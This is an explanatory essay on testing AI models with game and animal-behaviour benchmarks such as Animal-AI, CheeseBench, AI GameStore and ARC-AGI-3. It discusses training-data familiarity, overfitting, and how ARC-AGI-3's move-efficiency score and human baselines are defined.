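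In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, more than 60 teams submitted agents, most of them trained by reinforcement learning. Teams could train their agents in the arena with its objects but did not see the tests. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues gave 40 of the tasks, four from each level, to children aged six to ten. The 52 children in the analysis earned an average of 61% of the available points. The 30 agents that met the same minimum standard averaged 34%, and the best reached 49%.

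Agents and children did about equally well on the first two levels, but the children did better on all the others. The children had twice as much time for each task, to allow for slower reactions. The extra time can't explain why just recolouring the walls, floor and ceiling of an easy task significantly changed the agents' scores. Those changes wouldn't have affected an agent that could find its way to food in general.

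### Language models in the arena

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) put the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same arena, using a setup called LLM-AAI. Each model received a long prompt that explained the objects and gave tips on moving around, followed by three images of the arena from the player's position.

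The model replies with short commands. "Think" holds a sentence or two of planning and has no effect in the arena. "Turn" takes an angle in degrees, and "Go" takes a number of steps forwards or backwards. If no ball is in view, the model might write that the ball may be behind it and then turn 180 degrees. The harness converts the command into small movements and sends back one new image, with the current reward and health, only after the movements are finished. The model has access to everything it has seen and written in the current task, but it starts each new task with no memory of earlier ones.

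The models played the same 40 tasks as the children, three times each, so each model had twelve attempts per level. They passed some tasks on levels 1 and 2 and occasionally succeeded on levels 5, 6 and 8, but scored close to zero on most of the harder levels. They did not do better than the ten best entrants from 2019 on any level. The children did better than the models throughout, although on levels 4, 5, 9 and 10 the range of children's scores extended down to the models' low scores. In a second experiment on the first three levels, the prompt also included a worked example with images. The example made little difference overall, though GPT-4o improved on two levels and Gemini got worse on two.

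Mecattaf and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may lack the physical common sense of children, but they also describe several disadvantages the models had that were unrelated to common sense. A model that turned by 180 degrees could miss a ball to its right, because it saw nothing halfway through the turn. Models often lined up almost correctly with a ball, walked past it and had to start again, with only 30 replies per task. The children could adjust their course continuously, had practised beforehand and could learn from one task to the next.

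A failure on level 8 could therefore come from poor memory for hidden objects, from clumsy steering or from not recognising the ball in the image. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, offer a way to separate such causes, using many tasks that make different demands. For simple tasks in Animal-AI, their model of success is roughly

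*P(success) = σ(n − d) × σ(v − s)*

Here *n* is the player's ability to navigate and *d* is how hard the ball is to reach, given its distance and direction. The player's visual ability is *v*, and *s* is higher for smaller balls. The function *σ* turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies the two numbers because the player must be able to both see the ball and steer to it. The full model also allows for noise and for a preference for turning left or right.

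If a player reaches large balls at any distance but misses small ones nearby, the best fit will have a high *n* and a low *v*. Burden and colleagues fitted the model to 68 Olympics agents on 69 tasks. Agents that were better at one ability were mostly better at the other too, but some with middling scores were noticeably stronger in one. This kind of analysis would help with LLM-AAI, though four tasks per level is not much data to fit. The LLM-AAI scores are from 2024 and don't show how a current model would do.

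### Rodent experiments drawn in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, April 2026) avoids the problem of vision by turning nine standard experiments on rats and mice into grids of text characters. In the radial arm maze, for example, food lies at the ends of four of the eight arms, and the animal has to collect it all without entering any arm twice. In the shuttle box, a signal comes shortly before something unpleasant happens, and the animal has to learn to cross to the other side in time.

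The model receives none of this information. It gets the same prompt for all nine experiments, with general advice such as repeating whatever earns a reward, and must work out the goal from the rewards. It can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay still, and can send up to eight of these actions at a time. It can also keep up to 500 characters of notes.

Bugaud tested thirteen models. The table gives average success over the nine experiments for the seven proprietary models and the best open-weight one.

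| Player | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
| Rats and mice (estimate) | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (best open-weight model) | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |

The biggest difference was on the radial arm maze, where no open-weight model scored above 10%. Claude Opus 4.7 solved it every time, compared with an estimated 70% for rodents. The order was reversed on the shuttle box, where one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reached 95%, while most of the proprietary models scored between 10% and 40%. A basic reinforcement learner that stores its experience in a table scored 100% on the shuttle box but 0% on all the mazes. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models may be too cautious early on, when the rewards are hard to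 interpret, and so run out of time.

Four models scored higher than the rodents, but their lead is less certain than it looks. Each model played every experiment in three text views, and only its best view counted. The proprietary models had ten trials per view in most cases. With that many trials, a player with a true success rate of 50% in all three views would average about 63% on its best view. With the overhead map as the only view, scores were about 5 to 15 points lower, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%.

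The rodent figure is also rough. No rat or mouse played these versions. Bugaud estimated from published learning curves how often trained animals would meet a pass mark, and describes the results as order-of-magnitude reference points. The 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while rats that hadn't reached about 53%. The animals also had several training sessions, up to 30 for one of the memory tasks, whereas the models started with none. Claude Opus 4.7 clearly did much better than random play and the open-weight models, but the data can't show whether it did better than rodents.

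It is also doubtful whether the model and the rat had the same task. A rat in a maze sees the walls around it and may follow smells, but it never gets a map of the maze. The standard view in CheeseBench gives the model such a map, in a form that suits a system trained on text. In the Morris water maze, a mouse has to remember the position of a platform it can't see. The text version marks the platform with a symbol, and a simple route-finding program that looks for the symbol succeeds every time. A model could do the same without remembering anything about the place.

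Switching from text to images doesn't automatically make the test fairer. Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged 64.7% with text and 50.2% with pictures of the same experiments. Bugaud attributes the difference mainly to poor-quality pictures. Someone who saw only the score with pictures could easily mistake a problem with the images for a problem with learning.

A more basic difficulty is that these are some of the best-known experiments in psychology, and the models' training data very probably includes accounts of them. The prompt even calls the model "an embodied agent placed in a behavioral experiment". A model that recognises the eight arms could get the rule that each arm should be visited only once from its training data, whereas a rat would have to learn it in the maze. An experimenter could use a game that no textbook describes, or change the rule, for instance by rewarding the model for returning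 to the same arm, and see whether it learns the new rule as quickly.

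## Known games and games built to be new

A model may have learned the rule of the radial arm maze, or of any published game, from its training data, which very probably includes rule books, recorded matches and players' guides for every popular title. When a model plays one of these games well, its score doesn't show whether it worked out what to do or followed advice from that data. Test designers have responded by building games that nobody has written about, but it is hard to keep such games new for long.

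### What a win at a published game shows

Chess books list the standard openings move by move, and millions of recorded games are online. A model can recall its first few moves, but most games soon reach a position that nobody has recorded, and the model then has to choose moves without recalling them. A win is therefore decent evidence of skill at chess, but poor evidence that the model could learn an unfamiliar game, because it already had the rules and plenty of advice.

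Long adventure games test whether a player can keep track of where it has been over many hours. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the model GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, in which the player crosses a large map, trains a team of creatures and defeats a series of opponents. A player that loses track will get stuck. But fans have published complete walkthroughs, so a model that remembers one doesn't have to discover where to go next.

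GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on ARC-AGI-3, for which no walkthroughs existed when ARC Prize launched it. In July 2026 the model scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on a hidden set, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI then tripled its score by changing two settings in the harness, the software around the model, so at least part of the failure came from the harness. The two tests also differ in many other ways, so the low scores don't show that the model needs a guide.

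Knowledge of published games can also be a handicap. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Gregory Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, says early models failed on the new games because they misidentified them as Battleships or Pac-Man and kept treating them as those games. His interviewer had seen a post about Gemini's reasoning log, which included a guess that the game was a tennis game by Activision.

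### How secret puzzles became familiar

The first two editions of ARC relied on keeping the test secret as their defence. ARC Prize scored models on unpublished puzzles, each with its own rule. Gemini 3 still used the puzzles' colour code when nothing in its prompt explained it. It could have learned the code from the hundreds of public puzzles that use it, without any leak of the secret ones.

Knowing that 3 means green is a sign that a model is familiar with the format, though it does not solve a puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ARC Prize 2025* that this familiarity now helps models with both editions. They cannot tell whether developers caused it deliberately or how much it raises the scores. François Chollet created the original puzzles.

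*ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way a developer can prepare a model for puzzles the developer has never seen. The developer asks a model to invent and solve new puzzles in the same style. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the written reasoning that led to correct ones. The improved model then invents and solves more puzzles, and the process can be repeated to cover millions of them.

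Suppose a secret puzzle involves mirroring a shape and then recolouring its largest part. A training set of several million generated puzzles will probably include some that combine these steps in nearly the same way. A model trained on them can recognise the combination, while a person who has never seen anything like it has to infer the rule from about three examples. Both produce the same grid and are marked correct.

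It is uncertain how far this explains the high scores. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, relied heavily on generated puzzles and solved 24% of the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a small model. But it also trained the model further on the examples in each test puzzle, so the model still needed to adapt after practising in advance. CompressARC, a much smaller system, solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without any advance practice. It starts from random numbers and learns only from the puzzle it is solving.

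Chollet and colleagues accept that some of the progress is real. Reasoning models can now handle puzzles somewhat different from those they have seen, which is why broad practice helps them so much. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had risen to 91.25% by December 2026. By then, ARC Prize had concluded that hidden test material must differ in kind from the published examples.

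### Testing how fast a player learns

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025), by Ying, Collins, Chollet and colleagues, proposes measuring how quickly a player learns an unfamiliar game instead of how well it plays a familiar one. Earlier programs that mastered Go, StarCraft or Atari games had practised the same game for millions or billions of steps, so their skill was little evidence of how they would cope with a new one.

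The proposal is about world models. A world model is a player's internal account of an environment, including its objects, its rules and what causes what. A good one lets the player predict the result of an action before taking it. Ying and colleagues describe learning such a model with a formula from probability theory:

*P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × …*

Here *e* is what the player has observed so far, and *Ω₁* is a possible account of this particular game, such as what a mushroom does in Super Mario. *Ω₂* is more general knowledge, such as how platform games tend to work, and the dots stand for still more general knowledge. The first factor on the right is higher if the account explains the observations well, and the second is higher if the account was plausible to begin with. A player with good general knowledge can learn from very few observations because it considers only a few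 accounts plausible from the start.

On this view, no game is completely new, and a player with no general knowledge would have to consider every conceivable rule. Ying and colleagues call a game novel if its rules, its goal or the properties of its objects are unknown at first, or change during play, so that the player has to discover them by acting. A new level of a known game does not count, nor does the same game with different colours or a faster opponent. They also want the games to be easy for ordinary people to learn, because a game with arbitrary rules would be new to everyone but would reveal little about whether a machine can adapt to the human world. Finally, they want the games to vary, with some depending on physics and others on working out what another player wants.

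AutumnBench comes close to testing a player's world model directly. The player first explores a small grid world without any goal or reward. It then has to fill in a missing frame, find a frame that breaks the rules, or plan how to reach a given state. In one world, adding a grey block lowers a balloon, and a player that has discovered this rule can pick out the frame that breaks it.

Ying and colleagues admit that novelty is "ephemeral", since each game becomes familiar as people play it. They therefore want a process that keeps producing new games instead of a fixed collection. It could combine two existing games, or change the rules, the goal or the number of players in one. A very simple example would be chess with the moves of knights and bishops swapped. Any strong player can adjust to this, but memorized openings would be nearly useless.

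The paper is a proposal and reports no new experiment. A basic objection to it is that a system with enough varied training might adapt well without building a world model. Ying and colleagues doubt that such a system could learn as fast as people do, but they consider the question open.

### A hundred games copied from the charts

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried out a process of this kind in *AI GAMESTORE*, starting from games that people already enjoy. They argue that people invent games partly to practise skills they need in life, so a wide enough sample of human games should cover most of those skills.

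They took the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, for a total of 7,500 entries, and added 500 independent games from Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept only titles with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how well each would work as a short browser game with a numerical score, and 100 games remained.

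Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description. A language model also wrote scripts that pressed keys to test for bugs, and repaired the code until it passed. Then a member of the team played the game and asked for changes in plain English, about five times on average. The process took around half an hour per game. Rebuilding the games avoids copyright problems and lets the experimenters give every game keyboard controls and a pause function.

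The pause is necessary because a language model is far too slow for an action game. The harness stopped the game after every second of play. The model then received a description of the game, recent screenshots, its latest actions and its own notes, and chose key presses for each fifth of the next second. Seven models played each game three times, with two minutes of game time per attempt. The experimenters also recruited 106 people online, who each played ten of the games for two minutes without a pause.

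Ying and colleagues scaled the scores in each game so that the median human score was 100, and counted any model score below 1 as 1. They then took the geometric mean, which is the hundredth root of the product of the 100 scores, to keep a few very high scores from dominating the average.

| Model | Average score (median person = 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.49 |
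| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.07 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.68 |

The small differences between the top six could be due to chance. The averages also combine two different kinds of result. On 30 to 40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median, and on most of the others they reached 10 to 30%. If 35% of the games count as 1, a model's typical score on the rest must be about 26 to give a geometric mean of 8.26.

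Slow reactions do not seem to be the main reason, since the models did about equally badly on puzzles and turn-based games. Ying and colleagues report that models struggled most with games that require memory, planning or the discovery of hidden rules. That finding is based on few games, though. Human annotators rated each game from 0 to 5 for every ability, and the average was 0.20 for memory and 0.52 for discovering hidden rules. At most six of the 100 games can therefore have been rated 3 or higher for memory.

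The games are not very new either. In a separate study, people compared clips of the copies with clips of the originals and rated the similarity of their mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, against 16.8 for unrelated games. A model could use much of what it had read about the originals, and the prompt also described the game. AI GameStore therefore mainly tests how well a model plays, rather than whether it can find out how to play. This makes the low scores more striking, because familiarity should have helped. However, the models tested date from 2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger.

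New variants could make the games less familiar. In one of the copies, a mouse collects cheese while a cat walks along a single platform. Two students who were not on the team proposed variants of 30 games, including one of this game in which the cat leaves its platform and chases the mouse but sees only what is in its line of sight, so the player has to consider what the cat can see. The experiment did not include these variants, but comparing each with its original would be a good way to measure how much familiarity helps.

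### How ARC-AGI-3 tries to guarantee novelty

ARC Prize hired game developers to build games from scratch. Its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of handmade environments. The player has only a coloured grid and a few controls to work with. Nothing changes until the player acts, although one action can set off a short animation, so a slow player is at no disadvantage and the harness doesn't have to pause the game.

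The designers may rely only on core knowledge, the basic notions that children usually have before the age of four. In these games, those notions are objects that persist and collide, simple geometry such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and agents that pursue goals. The designers keep the games' names secret and give each game a four-character code, such as ls20, because a descriptive title might give away the goal.

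Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones require the player to combine what it has learned. The designers consider making later levels only bigger a mistake. Each game began as a half-page description for colleagues to criticise, and went into the collection only after people who had never seen it managed to finish it.

To check that two games differ, the designers compare the programs that would solve them. Let *A* and *B* be the lengths of two separate programs, one for each game, and *C* the length of a single program that solves both. The games are probably too alike if

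*C ≤ (A + B) / 2*

that is, if the joint program is at least 50% shorter than the separate ones put together. The reasoning is that a method for one game should be of little use in the next.

This threshold is generous. If the separate programs have 100 lines each and a program of 120 lines solves both games, the two solutions have about 80 lines in common, but the games still pass because 120 is only 40% less than 200. Any program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so if the separate programs were as short as possible, *C* could never be smaller than the larger of *A* and *B*. Two games would then fail only if *A* and *B* were equal and one program of that length could solve both. Real programs contain some waste, so the check will catch more than exact duplicates, but it still allows a collection in which all the games closely resemble each other.

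The designers also make sure that a player acting at random will rarely win. Their software maps the states a level can be in and the actions that lead from one to another, then uses the map to estimate how often random play would win. The limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance. The designers accept some lucky wins on first levels, and a random player finishes the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

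But a player can do better than random without understanding much. Before the launch, ARC Prize held a competition with three public and three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small image-processing network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture and tried those first. It scored 12.58% on the hidden games and completed 18 levels. The runner-up kept a map of the frames it had seen. ARC Prize describes both as searches that relied on chancing upon a winning combination, which is one reason the final scoring also counts moves.

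The finished collection has 135 games. The 25 public games demonstrate the format and are deliberately easier. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, so the games pass through the developers' systems during a test and could leak. The other 55 games are fully private and are used for the competition, where entrants submit their code and ARC Prize runs it. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. In its account of the competition's first milestone prize, ARC Prize (2026) reports one prize-winner's remark that tests on the public games did not reliably predict his place on the leaderboard.

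### One game from the player's side

Ying and colleagues' 2025 paper includes one of these games as an example. The screen shows several tiles made up of coloured cells, and a separate yellow cell at the bottom. A player who tries the available actions will find within a few moves that the tiles slide left and right but not up or down, because each move has a clear result.

The goal is harder to discover, because the game gives no sign that the player is getting closer. The player has to notice that the lone cell is yellow, like certain cells in the tiles, and guess that the yellow cells belong together. The level ends when the player slides the tiles so that these cells form a straight line. A player with no idea of the goal could slide tiles for a long time without learning anything new.

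Other public games are more complex. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that ARC Prize tested in September 2026, played a maze game called tu93 using a programming tool. The model started with a program to navigate the maze, then added rules for fighting guards, and later a model of how the patrols move. It also compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is very close to the kind of learning that Ying and colleagues wanted games to test.

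The sliding tiles require little more than core knowledge, since the player has to recognise objects, colours and a straight line. But the lone yellow cell follows a convention of puzzle games, where a piece set apart from the board often shows the player what to match. The game ls20 gives the player three lives, as arcade games have done for decades. Someone who had never played a video game would probably need longer to understand either convention, so the games may draw on a little more than a four-year-old knows. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about video games, so they have the same advantage as most human players.

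### What stays new after the format is public

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* dates the release of the first three games to 17 July 2025, months before the test launched in March 2026. By the time Astra nearly completed the test in September 2026, developers had known the format for fourteen months and had been able to use 25 sample games for about six.

The rules of each private game were presumably still new to the models. But a model could have learned the features that all games in the collection share: the grid, the few controls, the easy first level and later levels that combine earlier lessons. In the formula for learning a world model, this is part of *Ω₂*, the general knowledge that makes some accounts of a new game more plausible than others. A model with more of this knowledge would need fewer observations to work out the rules of a new game.

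The human testers also acquired some of this knowledge. Each played about nine games in a single session, so the format was new to them only in the first. But they had minutes to get used to it, while a developer could give a model the equivalent of years of practice. Each individual game was new to both the testers and the models, but their experience of similar games may differ enormously.

### Two kinds of overfitting

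In machine learning, overfitting means learning the details of the training material so closely that the result does not carry over to new cases. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two forms. One of them, task-specific overfitting, means preparing a system with knowledge of particular games and then testing it on those same games. ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, which shows that a perfect score on them does not require intelligence. ARC Prize therefore excludes results on the public games from its official leaderboard.

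Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for games of this type in general. A developer might train a model on many generated lookalike games or write suitable strategies into the harness. The system then does well on games it has never seen but does not improve at anything else. ARC Prize wants to measure general ability, so it also tries to discount these gains.

Its main example is a harness from Duke University. The researchers developed it on three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness raised the score on a version of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that purpose-built harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But TR87 was not one of the three development games, so the harness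 carried over very well to at least one new game. The example better supports the conclusion that special preparation helps on some unseen games but not others.

Hidden games protect well against task-specific overfitting, because a developer cannot prepare a model for a particular game without access to it. But developers can still train on similar games, which raises the score on hidden games too. ARC Prize tests only models on general sale, and Kamradt says it asks each developer whether and how it trained on ARC. Both measures depend on developers' honesty, and a company can give a model extensive practice at games before selling it for general use.

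Astra scored up to 99.9% on the semi-private games, and in November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%. Overfitting to these specific games is unlikely to explain the scores unless the games leaked, but training on similar games is harder to rule out. ARC Prize's report on Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI had trained it on similar games.

The results give only indirect evidence. Astra did far better when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. This would make little difference to a player that already knew the solutions, so Astra must have been learning something about each game as it played. But a model with long practice at similar games would also need to remember what it had just learned, so this result does not rule out such practice.

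A system prepared for the format can score high. The winner of the 2026 competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with a system built for these games, Faisal reports. Its June entry had used an open model with 27 billion parameters, and the team found that hand-designed tools made the model play worse. So not every kind of preparation helps, and the competition result does not show how much a commercial model might have gained from training.

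A more direct test would give Astra a game with hidden rules in a format that ARC Prize has never used. AutumnBench's grid worlds might work, if they have not become training material. If Astra learned them as quickly as people do, special practice would be a weaker explanation for its skill. A sharp drop in performance would suggest that much of its skill is specific to ARC-AGI-3's format, provided the experimenters had ruled out problems with the harness and the display.

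The answer matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a model would do in a situation unlike anything its developers prepared it for. It hardly matters to a company that wants a model to operate unfamiliar software of a common type, because the company can be content with a model that learned to explore by practicing on similar software.

Soon after the launch, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired, told Push to Talk that practice on the public games would probably not carry over to the private ones because they were too dissimilar. He also expected that only a system built on entirely new principles would master the test. About half a year later, Astra came close to a perfect score. If OpenAI trained it on a large number of similar games, the private games were less different than Donkers thought, though he may have been right that models struggle to learn without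 such preparation. Otherwise, he underestimated how well a language model can learn an unfamiliar game.

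## Scoring play against human players

To get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a model has to finish every game in about as few moves as people needed on their first attempt. The score compares the model with a particular group of people, so its meaning depends on who they were and how ARC Prize counted their moves.

### Why ARC Prize counts moves

A player who doesn't understand a game can still win it by trying everything. In the game vc33, StochasticGoose, the small network that won the 2025 preview competition, made nearly 350 clicks without result before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Most people try a few things and then act on what they learn. An experimenter who records only whether the player won can't tell these two ways of playing apart.

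ARC Prize divides a player's moves into exploration (finding out how the game works) and execution (carrying out a plan). Blind search needs so much exploration that it is easy to see in the total number of moves. One entry in the preview competition completed 12 levels with 278,158 moves and scored 3.64%. Another crashed often and completed only one level, but it used just 79 moves in all and scored 3.70%. It is debatable whether one quick level is worth as much as twelve slow ones, and ARC Prize has since changed the scoring formula to give the easy first levels less weight.

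The idea behind the score comes from François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because enough training data or built-in rules can produce almost any level of skill. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. In a new game, the number of moves is a simple measure of experience. It doesn't measure prior knowledge, which ARC Prize tries to control through the design of the games.

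A player could also use less time or computation, or take less risk. *ARC-AGI-3* reduces all of these to the number of moves and calls this an "opinionated decision". Its formula is modelled on a robot navigation score that gives credit only if the robot reaches its goal and deducts some for detours.

### The formula

The score is called RHAE, for Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each completed level, let *h* be the human baseline, a typical number of moves for people who completed the level, and *a* the model's number of moves. The level score is

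*S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)*

A model that matches the baseline number of moves scores 1. One that needs twice as many scores 0.25, because the ratio of baseline moves to the model's moves is squared. Without squaring, it would score 0.5, which ARC Prize considered too generous.

Within a game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because a player can sometimes get through the first levels by luck. If a game has *n* levels and the model completes the first *k*, the game score is

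*E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )*

The first expression caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels the model completed, so very fast play on some levels cannot make up for unfinished ones. The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose a model completes three levels of a five-level game. The human move counts are 10, 12 and 20, and the model's are 10, 24 and 25. The level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.64, and the game score is (1 + 0.5 + 1.92) / 15 = 22.8%. Even perfect play on those three levels would have scored only 6/15, or 40%, because levels 4 and 5 are worth the other 60%.

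The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* differs slightly from this one. It caps the ratio *h/a* at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current methodology page also limits the level score to 1.15, so the cap applies after squaring. A model reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline.

The difference matters only when fast play on some levels makes up for slow play on another. A model that finishes all five levels and reaches the cap on the first four needs 0.7 on the last one for a full score, so it can use about 20% more moves than the baseline on that level. Under the printed formula, it could use 68% more.

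Testing the strongest models costs tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops a run once the model has used five times the human count on a level. Any level that a model completes therefore earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. ARC Prize calls the cutoff's effect on scores negligible, since completing the level more slowly would have earned less than 4%. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a model that needs six times the human count on level 2, and would have understood the game from then on, loses everything it could have earned on the later levels.

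Scores from before April 14, 2026 also follow slightly different rules. Until then, the baseline was the second-best human player on each level, and the cap was 100% (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the lowest number of moves. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. The new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point.

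### Slow play and unfinished levels

A low RHAE score can come from slow play or unfinished levels, and the total doesn't show which. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes SARBLOH, an agent that completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public games. Its median ratio of moves to the human baseline was 0.77, and 62% of the completed levels earned the maximum of 115%, but its overall score was only 59.4%. The 40 levels it never completed probably account for most of the loss, since they come at the end of their games, where the weights are highest.

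ARC Prize had expected models to use many more moves than people, even on games they could finish. Blind search still does, but ARC Prize found that the strongest models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. In one run, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels. Counting moves therefore still detects trial and error well, but it separates strong models from people less well than ARC Prize had hoped.

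### The human study

The baselines come from tests at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's post about the human data gives 458 participants. The participants were members of the public, and ARC Prize did not select them for any skill. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game the person finished. Nobody told the participants the rules of the games or that the tests were related to AI.

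Each person had one attempt at a game. They could restart the current level, but the experimenters asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Around ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Otherwise the game went back to its developer, who could watch recordings to see where people got stuck.

ARC Prize published the results for the 25 public games, and players differed widely. This table covers five of the games.

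| Game | Players | Finished | Levels completed by the ten best players |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| ft09 | 10 | 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| lf52 | 11 | 4 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 1, 1 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |

Only two people finished bp35 and only two finished sp80. Most bp35 players got close to the end, while about half of the sp80 players got no further than the second level. Over all 25 games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. On 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished.

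The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed had stopped long before the time limit. Some might have finished if they had been more patient or been offered a larger bonus. But ARC Prize left out sessions in which people rushed through the games without much effort, and didn't count attempts of 30 moves or fewer, which probably makes the human results look somewhat better.

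### What "humans score 100%" means

When ARC Prize writes that humans score 100%, it means that at least two people finished every game and that a player who matches the baseline gets full marks. It does not mean that an average person would score 100%. The table lists all ten results for ft09, so we can calculate the highest average those players could have had. A player who completed three of the six levels could score at most 6/21, or 29%. If all ten players had been as fast as the baseline on every level they completed, they would have averaged 46%.

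ARC Prize sets a separate baseline for each level, the median among people who completed it. Weaker players drop out before the last levels, which count most, so on those levels a model is compared with the better players. In the game sp80, only two people set the baseline for the final level.

In *momom2's Shortform*, forum user momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for early models "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get that result. The criticism of the 100% figure is fair, since it follows from the way ARC Prize defined the baseline. But there was a real difference, because most people who tried the public games completed at least a few levels, while the models of March 2026 scored close to zero. momom2 exaggerates in describing the score as close to a binary measure of whether a model matches the best human, because a model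 that needs 25% more moves than the baseline still earns 64% for the level. momom2 is right, though, that the score hides superhuman play. Astra used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the baseline, but earned almost no credit for this because of the cap.

Requiring two people to finish a game also does not reliably exclude games that most people would fail. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that some of the earlier puzzles that few people can solve will pass by chance. If only one person in ten can finish a game, and ten people try it, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of them will finish it. A collection with many such games can be "100% solvable by humans" even though most people would fail much of it.

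*Schema* (2026) reports results on DiG-bench, a set of 70 text games with hidden rules. The human figure is again 100%, but here it means that at least one first-time player solved each game. Claude Opus 5 won 71.4%, so this does not show that it was worse than a typical person.

MazeBench, a three-dimensional world with 256 rooms and 100 gems, compares models with the 50 best human players on a public leaderboard. These players had collected a median of 29 gems and played for an average of 37.2 hours. GPT-6 Astra, running in *Schema*'s harness, collected 33 gems in 36 hours. Beating this median is more impressive than beating that of ordinary players, though it is still less than a third of the gems.

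### Two descriptions of the median

*ARC-AGI-3* and the methodology page define the baseline as the "upper median". If four people completed a level, the baseline is the third-best result. ARC Prize's September 2026 post on Astra calls it the median, which for four people would normally be halfway between the second and third results.

If the four people needed 20, 24, 36 and 50 moves, the upper median would be 36 and the ordinary median 30. A model that needed 33 moves would score the maximum of 1.15 against the upper median and 0.83 against the ordinary one. The post's wording is probably just a simplification, because the methodology page explains the upper median with examples. Since Astra was usually far below the baseline, the choice of median would matter little for its results, but could matter for a model that needs about as many moves as people do.

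### Money, time and thinking

Astra's best run scored 99.9% and cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human player at $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. If people finish 42% of the games they try, as they did with the public games, each finished game would cost about $35 including the bonus. Astra was about ten times as expensive.

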